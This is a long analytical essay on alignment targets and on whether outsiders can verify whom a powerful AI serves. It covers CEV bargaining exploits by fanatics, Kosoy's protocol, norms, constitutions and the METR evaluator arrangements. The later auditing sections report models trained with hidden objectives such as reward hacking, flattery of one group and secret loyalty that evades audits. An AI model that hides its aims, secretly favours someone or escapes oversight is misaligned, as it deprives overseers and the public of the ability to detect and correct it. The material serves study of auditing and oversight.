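Yudkowsky described a similar arrangement for CEV. Everyone has a delegate in an imaginary parliament, and the delegates negotiate as if a lottery would settle the vote, though it never does. This forces even a large majority to offer a minority something. Bostrom had suggested the procedure in 2009 to help one person who is unsure which moral theory is right, with delegates representing the theories. Cederborg (2023) argues in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* that the procedure is disastrous when the delegates represent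 people, because some people want to hurt others, a problem that seldom arises between moral theories.

He imagines a small group of fanatics who believe that heretics, meaning everyone else, deserve the worst punishment the AI can devise. They aren't bluffing to get a better deal. Yudkowsky later gave a version with numbers. Suppose 1% of people are fanatics, and an ordinary person values a wonderful future at 1 and an empty one at 0. Without a deal, ordinary people face a 99% chance of the wonderful future and a 1% chance of the punishment.

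| Value of the worst punishment to an ordinary person | Value of the lottery | What ordinary people would accept to avoid the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.89 | A slightly less wonderful future |
| −100 | −0.01 | An empty future |
| −1,000 | −9.01 | A certain punishment nine times as bad as the wonderful future is good |

The fanatics also gain from such a deal, because they would rather have a guaranteed lesser punishment than a 1% chance of the full one. In the middle row, they can take all the resources. In the bottom row, nearly everybody votes for their own torment, and each delegate represents his client perfectly. Yudkowsky accepted the argument and wrote that it gave "more-than-sufficient reason" not to start from such a lottery.

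The same rule rewards milder hatred. In another of Cederborg's examples, Steve wants everyone else to suffer but will settle for extra influence over distant galaxies. The more he wants people to suffer, the more influence he gets. The fanatics could also divide their victims by letting heretics escape punishment if they convert and vote to punish the rest.

One of the commenters' objections was that human preferences have limits, so that beyond some point an even worse punishment makes little difference. The table shows that this objection could hold, because 1% of the population gains little if the worst punishment is only ten times as bad as the best future is good. The 1% can take everything only once the punishment is about 99 times as bad. Cederborg replies that a superintelligence could think of something far worse than anything a person can imagine.

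Other commenters argued that true fanatics are rare, and that people who call for eternal torture are confused and would change their minds on reflection. One fanatic in a million would need a punishment about a million times as bad. In a discussion of *Managing risks while trying to do good*, Dai suspected that such wishes come largely from status games and may not reflect what people truly value, but he wouldn't want to rely on this. Cederborg answered that people in earlier centuries wrote long private meditations on whether they themselves deserved hell, which would be odd if they were only showing off. He admitted that diarists may have hoped for readers, or may have been practising remorse to show it more convincingly.

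### What denosing does for the heretics

Cederborg's argument doesn't apply directly to Kosoy's main proposal, because the fallback there is everyone's death, which is much less frightening than a chance of torture. But fanatics could still have bargaining power over heretics if they think a world of unpunished heretics is worse than no world at all. Suppose there is one fanatic and one heretic, and death is worth 0 to both.

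| | Value to the fanatic | Value to the heretic | The fanatic's denosed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI leaves the heretic in peace | −5 | 10 | 5 |
| The AI punishes the heretic | 5 | 1 | 5 |

Without denosing, the fanatic rejects peace, and the only possible deal is punishment. Denosing makes him indifferent in the first round, so the AI chooses peace. He can ask for punishment again in the second round, but the heretic would be worse off agreeing and can refuse. However, the fanatic then ends up with something he thinks is worse than death, so Kosoy's original guarantee no longer holds for him.

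This works as long as the fanatic cares about what heretics experience. Cederborg's fanatics also care about how the AI acts. When a commenter suggested deleting all knowledge of the heretics from the fanatics' minds, Cederborg replied that this wouldn't satisfy them, because they think it deeply wrong for any AI to let a heretic go unpunished. They object even where nobody can observe what the AI does, so only the stronger version of denosing would remove their objection.

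Simulated copies are harder to deal with, because denosing still lets the fanatic ask for an experience that contains a suffering copy of the heretic. He might even want to become the suffering heretic, or to clone himself ten billion times and turn every clone into the suffering heretic. Denosing is supposed to respect these wishes because they are about his own future.

Kosoy hopes for an operator that would give the fanatic no say over running another user's program. If someone can build it, it might protect the clones too. It wouldn't protect a new mind that the AI invents for the fanatic to punish, because that mind isn't a copy of any user.

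Other people's compassion might protect an invented victim, but denosing can weaken that protection too. In the first round, the AI scores outcomes for Dana as if the fanatic were having whatever experiences she would like him to have. Dana's wish to stop the victim's pain has no effect in that round if the pain counts as part of the fanatic's experience, but it does have an effect if the pain counts as something no user observes directly. Kosoy's short description doesn't make clear which case applies to created minds.

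Cederborg suggests a different fix, in which the AI would consider a preference about Steve only if the preference expressed concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve. The AI would then still consider other people's kind wishes, which the first round of denosing ignores along with the hostile ones. But somebody has to judge what counts as concern. The devout farmer may sincerely believe that Dana would be better off without her partner, and inquisitors have claimed to torture heretics for the good of their souls.

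Choosing a fallback that gives threats less weight might also help. The philosopher David Gauthier required that what people bring to a bargain respect a minimal morality, so that nobody could profit from having coerced others. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor uses mathematics to look for fallback points that depend less on threats, but considers the question open. A rule that only removed the reward for bluffing wouldn't stop Cederborg's fanatics, who really want the heretics to suffer.

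### Other rules favour other extremists

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), also by Cederborg, extends the argument to other ways of combining people's wishes.

| Rule | Who gets extra power |
|---|---|
| An option wins if it beats every other in a majority vote | A united majority of 51%, even if it hardly cares about the issue |
| The AI adds up utility functions after putting them on a common scale | People for whom only one outcome is acceptable |
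| Delegates negotiate as if a lottery would decide | Those who most want to hurt others |
| The AI may only do things that make nobody worse off | Nobody, because among billions of people every action hurts someone |

The second row is the least obvious. Suppose the AI rescales every utility function to have a variance of 1 across all *n* options. An ordinary person rates half the options at 1 and half at 0, while Bob rates one option at 1 and all the others at 0. After rescaling, the gap between best and worst is 2 for the ordinary person and about √*n* for Bob. If there are 3 × 10²⁰ options, Bob outvotes more than eight billion people, whichever option he prefers. A superintelligence choosing how to arrange the world would have far more options than that.

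The claim in the last row is true if the AI judges who is "worse off" by comparing each action with the world as it is now. If the comparison is with everyone's death instead, nearly any decent future makes nearly everyone better off, which is why there are options to choose from in Kosoy's bargain.

Cederborg objects that under all these rules, the AI acquires wishes about how Steve should live, but Steve, as one person among billions, has no real influence over which ones. He argues that this is unavoidable in any AI that does what a group wants. In his example, Dave likes to crack his knuckles, everyone else would like him to be a person who doesn't, and nobody cares about autonomy or rights. An AI that carries out the group's will would change Dave, but one that gives him a say over wishes about himself would leave him alone. A bargain with denosing would also leave him alone, so by Cederborg's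 definition an AI that follows it may not be a group AI, even though every member takes part in the bargain.

The sole-user design fails the same test, since the farmer has no say in what Dana's AI wants for him. But it exposes him to only one person's malice, so if Dana is decent, no fanatic can demand anything. An AI that serves all of humanity also serves some of the cruellest people alive, so its rule must give them no more than their share of power. The farmer would be right to prefer Dana to the parliament with its lottery, unless he thought she was likely to be one of the fanatics. He would probably be right to prefer a bargain with a working form of denosing to Dana.

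### Agreeing on norms instead

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an AI's makers align it with standards for its role, such as that of a general assistant, rather than with people's combined preferences. The people the AI affects would negotiate those standards. Many AIs would then serve different people and purposes, each under rules its stakeholders had accepted.

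They describe what a good assistant might be like. It doesn't assume it knows what its user wants, and it leaves hard choices to her. It respects other people's values as well as hers, so it might talk her out of hurting someone in anger and refuse to do the harm itself if she asked. The farmer would then have some protection even if Dana didn't care about him.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think much current training already works in roughly this way. People who rate a chatbot's answers usually judge whether they are helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they personally enjoy them. The two can conflict. Most users might enjoy an AI that could write out copyrighted stories, so adding up their preferences would favour such an AI. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might instead have a veto, on the principle that rules should be ones nobody could reasonably reject.

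This principle deals with the fanatics more simply than denoising does. A heretic can reasonably reject a rule that lets an AI torture heretics, however strongly the fanatics want it. People also gain less by misstating their utility functions, though they could still exaggerate their objections. But a fanatic can also reject every rule that leaves heretics alone, and somebody has to decide that his objection is unreasonable. The principle therefore still requires filtering out extreme members, but by judging their reasons. That is some improvement, because people can argue in public about whether a reason is good more easily than about whether a utility function is an outlier.

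Reasonable people may also disagree about norms. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) describes how AIs trained by methods meant to produce cooperation can fail to cooperate when several norms would each have worked. For example, if Dana and the farmer are sharing two acres of land, and she insists on the bargaining rule that gives her one acre while he insists on the rule that gives him one and a third, they have claimed more land than there is.

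Law is one way to settle such disputes. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, argues for a "law-first approach" to alignment. Courts and legislatures already have procedures for choosing between norms and changing them later, which Kosoy's single bargain lacks. But laws differ between countries, and some have been terrible. In 1800, for example, an AI bound to the law would have returned escaped slaves to their owners.

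Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that anyone able to build an AI for all humanity would do so. AI companies have to raise money and obey their own governments, and an attempt at impartial benevolence could turn into a "tyranny of creator values". A commenter on *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* likewise expects developers to choose an AI that follows instructions, because it is easier to build than one aligned to anybody's values. A company would give up less by following agreed norms than by giving its AI to the whole world, since it could keep its product and its customers.

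Agreed norms may also protect people less if one AI becomes much more powerful than all the others. An ordinary assistant that breaks the rules faces courts, competitors and other AIs. A superintelligence with no rivals would follow the norms only if its builders had aligned it with those norms, and the farmer would have little evidence of that besides the builders' word.

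## Can outsiders check whom the AI serves?

Every arrangement so far leaves the farmer relying on the builders' promise. He has to know that an AI meant for Dana won't serve the head of the laboratory instead, or that an AI meant for the whole town includes him among its users. He has to find this out before launch, because a confident AI with the wrong user won't step down when somebody points out the mistake.

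### What the specification settles

Suppose Kosoy's protocol is finished and its builders publish all of it. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes the user as whoever shares a short causal loop with the AI. Competent outsiders could check that the final rule identifies the user this way and contains no clause favouring a particular person, and that the AI discards any hypothesis with several users or none. They could also examine the numbers that set how agent-like something must be to count as an agent and how tight its loop must be to count as a user.

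Outsiders can't learn from any of this who the user will be. The same program would serve whoever was in the room, whether that was Dana or the head of the laboratory. Even an inspector who had proved every theorem about the program wouldn't know whose values it would adopt.

With a group rule, whom the AI serves could depend less on chance, because "everyone alive at launch" means the same eight billion people wherever the machine is. But inspectors would also have to check the bargaining rule, including any filter that removes people with extreme values, and nobody has written such a rule into Kosoy's protocol.

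### What depends on launch day

| What the farmer needs to know | What the specification tells him | What someone has to check at launch |
|---|---|---|
| The rule favours nobody by name | Everything | That the machine is running this program |
| Dana is the user | Nothing | Who is really at the other end of the loop |
| Nobody else is a user | How tight a loop must be | Who else can see the AI's output and respond |
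| No other copy serves someone else | Nothing | Whether anyone has started the program elsewhere |
| The AI has understood Dana | How it infers her values | What evidence about her past it receives |

The obvious remedy is to send witnesses, but a witness in the room could ruin the launch. Kosoy warns that the room must contain no other agent. A witness who reads the terminal, and whose reactions the camera picks up, has much the same loop with the AI as Dana has. The AI would then find two users in the true description of the world and discard it, which leaves only false descriptions. (This follows from the rule as Kosoy states it, though she doesn't discuss witnesses.)

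Witnesses could watch over a one-way video link instead. Seeing the AI's output doesn't complete a loop if nothing the witnesses do reaches the AI quickly. They would probably also want a button to stop the launch, and the designers would have to make sure the button didn't turn whoever held it into a second user.

Whoever controls the hardware could defeat all of this. Dana might sit at a terminal connected to nothing while the head of the laboratory used the real one in another building. The builders could publish a digital fingerprint of the program, a short code that changes if anyone alters it, and inspectors could compare that with the fingerprint of the program on the machine. This would show only what was on the machine when they looked. Someone could replace the program an hour later, or could have started a copy the night before.

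Dana's past raises a similar problem. The AI has to reconstruct it from traces such as photographs and purchase records, which somebody could destroy or fake. A very capable AI might notice the tampering, since real events leave so many traces that forging all of them is hard. That is a reason to expect the AI to get her past right, but it doesn't help the farmer check whether it has.

Kosoy wants researchers to test the protocol's assumptions on scaled-down models before anyone builds a superintelligence with it. Such tests could show that the method finds the right user in a small model, but not who will be present when the superintelligence is launched. She invites criticism and supports a global moratorium that would bind her too. But without a moratorium, she doesn't promise to wait for a worldwide academic consensus, which she thinks would never come.

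### Looking for hidden aims in today's models

Nobody has a PSI machine to inspect, but researchers have practised finding hidden aims in language models. In an *auditing game*, one group trains a model to have a hidden aim, and other people try to discover it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a game in which the model's aim was *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Three of the four teams found the hidden aim.

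Four teams are too few to say much about which methods work, and people who have learned the answer can't repeat the test. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore used an AI investigator, which they could run as often as they liked. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these behaviours were fairly harmless, such as flattering everyone, but they also included a slight preference for one country's interests. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to their hidden behaviours.

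The investigator, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each target and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

| What the investigator could use | How often it succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a helper model that writes many varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
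| Conversation, plus summaries of tests by another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus a tool that pushes the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Two of the extra tools made the investigator perform worse. Models pushed towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, so the investigator followed false leads. In runs where it read the summaries, it asked the target only about a third as many questions, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test suspicions that came from the summaries. In other cases it had good evidence but drew the wrong conclusion.

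One of the 14 behaviours resembles the farmer's problem. The model gave only praise to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary conversation rarely revealed this, because the investigator had no reason to pose as one of those researchers. Another tool made the model write the human's side of a conversation, and the model invented people who worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the investigator found the favouritism in 14 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 15 of 16 on another.

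An AI's loyalty to one person can be hard to detect. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that auditors rarely found such a loyalty, though they did somewhat better when they knew whom the AI favoured.

A clean audit should therefore reassure the farmer only a little. Suppose he thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI has a hidden aim. Auditors who detect such aims 58% of the time then examine it and find nothing. If they never raise false alarms, his estimate should fall to about 4.5%. For the hardest group of models in *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. At that rate, his estimate should fall only to about 8%. Real auditors would also have to work out which of their ten guesses was right, and they could make ten guesses about a model with no hidden aim too.

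These rates don't predict how well audits would work on a superintelligence. Auditors in late 2026 have much stronger models than Haiku 4.5, which should help them, but a stronger target may also be better at hiding. Sheshadri and colleagues think the behaviours they planted may be easier to find than ones that emerge gradually in training. The audits' success also depended heavily on how they trained the target, and nobody knows which kind of training best represents a future system.

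Audits of this sort would be useful for a project that trains a model to favour a particular person. They would reveal much less about PSI, because it favours nobody until it encounters its user, which happens only after launch.

### Rules the AI learns

The AI itself could provide some protection by refusing to serve a would-be ruler. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution tells Claude to do this even if the would-be ruler is Anthropic, and compares it to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. The constitution also gives the most weight to Anthropic's instructions, then to those of businesses that build products on Claude, then to those of the people who use the products. Outsiders can therefore at least read whom Claude is supposed to obey and when it is supposed to refuse.

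The constitution doesn't cover every model. It applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and the company told *Time* that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution" (Abiri, 2026, *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*). This is a serious gap, because a refusal to help seize power matters most in an army.

Abiri describes a dispute over other limits on military use. In February 2026 the Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, relying on its contract rather than the constitution. The government labelled the company a supply-chain risk and banned its technology. The military was still using Claude in March to help identify targets in Iran, because Claude was too deeply embedded in classified systems to remove quickly. Outsiders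 would find it even harder to remove an AI from systems they don't control.

The constitution also doesn't bind Anthropic the way a country's constitution binds its government. A commentary in Lawfare, a legal publication, notes that a real constitution limits rulers to protect the people they rule, which this one isn't meant to do. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* calls it an alignment tool rather than a source of legal liability. If Anthropic trained a model that broke these rules, the farmer couldn't sue the company for violating its constitution.

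The company can also rewrite the document. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that it is far too early to make amendments difficult, because the text is at best a second draft on extremely hard questions and will need corrections. That seems right, but making the text easy to amend also makes it easy to weaken, and somebody who wanted Claude's successor to serve him could start by deleting the passage about power.

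Abiri's deeper complaint is that the public can read the rules but has no say in them. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about a thousand Americans to help write principles for an AI. The resulting principles overlapped with the company's own by roughly half, and a model trained on them showed less bias and performed equally well on language and reasoning tasks. The 2026 constitution doesn't mention the experiment.

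If the training works, the constitution could stop someone from using an ordinary copy of Claude to plan a coup, but it couldn't stop someone who trains a different model. Unlike inspectors and company boards, it might still protect people from an AI that no longer deferred to anyone, because refusing to help with a coup would be part of the AI's values. People would then depend on that AI's judgement of which power is legitimate, and they could no longer correct it.

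### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders can't see most of what happens inside an AI company, so a few companies have let evaluators in. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help criminals or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see that evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six received company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

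Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed the company to this in September. The evaluators' role was to include reporting incidents and helping to assess both the finished models and how Anthropic trains them. Access to training helps because anyone who wants a model to favour them has to interfere with its training at some point, and the traces may be easier to find there than in the model's conversations.

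METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

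The evaluators can disagree with the company in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is some evidence of independence, but only a mild test because both sides agreed on the level of danger.

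Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, which removes one reason to please the companies it assesses. But METR's work depends on access that those companies provide, so Gyges's objection about authority still applies.

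OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies had to approve any non-public information that METR disclosed. No redacted information was important to the report's conclusions unless the report noted otherwise. The study was a pilot that looked for misalignment in AI agents working inside the companies. An AI secretly loyal to a chief executive might pass such a test, because it would be well aligned with that executive.

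Outside evaluators would make a secret plan harder to carry out, since the plotters would have to hide it from people with access to the company's internal tools. If the evaluators found it, they could warn the public, but somebody else would have to stop the launch. The company could end their access first, or the plotters could use a machine the evaluators had never seen. After launch, a superintelligence could ignore their report or control what they saw.

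### Who controls the company

A company's board could stop a launch that evaluators warned about, if its members weren't part of the plan. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, holds some of the power over the board. Anthropic designed it so that trustees with no financial stake in the company would eventually choose a majority of the directors. This makes it harder for investors to push the company into a reckless launch, and a chief executive who wanted to become the AI's sole user would face directors who didn't owe him their seats.

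But directors act through other people. Dismissing a chief executive or ordering staff to cut the power works only if the directors learn of the plan in time and the staff obey. Under Kosoy's protocol, control of the company doesn't even determine whom the AI serves. An engineer who owns no shares could become the user by getting into the room first while the company's sole owner was elsewhere.

It would be safer if no company could launch the AI alone. Several groups that distrust one another could each hold a key that the machine needs to start, compare the program's fingerprint and watch Dana over their own video links. The farmer wouldn't have to trust any one group, as long as they didn't all conspire against him. Someone could still steal a copy and run it elsewhere, so the groups would also have to guard every copy and watch any other computer powerful enough to run one. The keys would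 stop being useful once the AI started, unless Dana's values gave it a reason to respect them.
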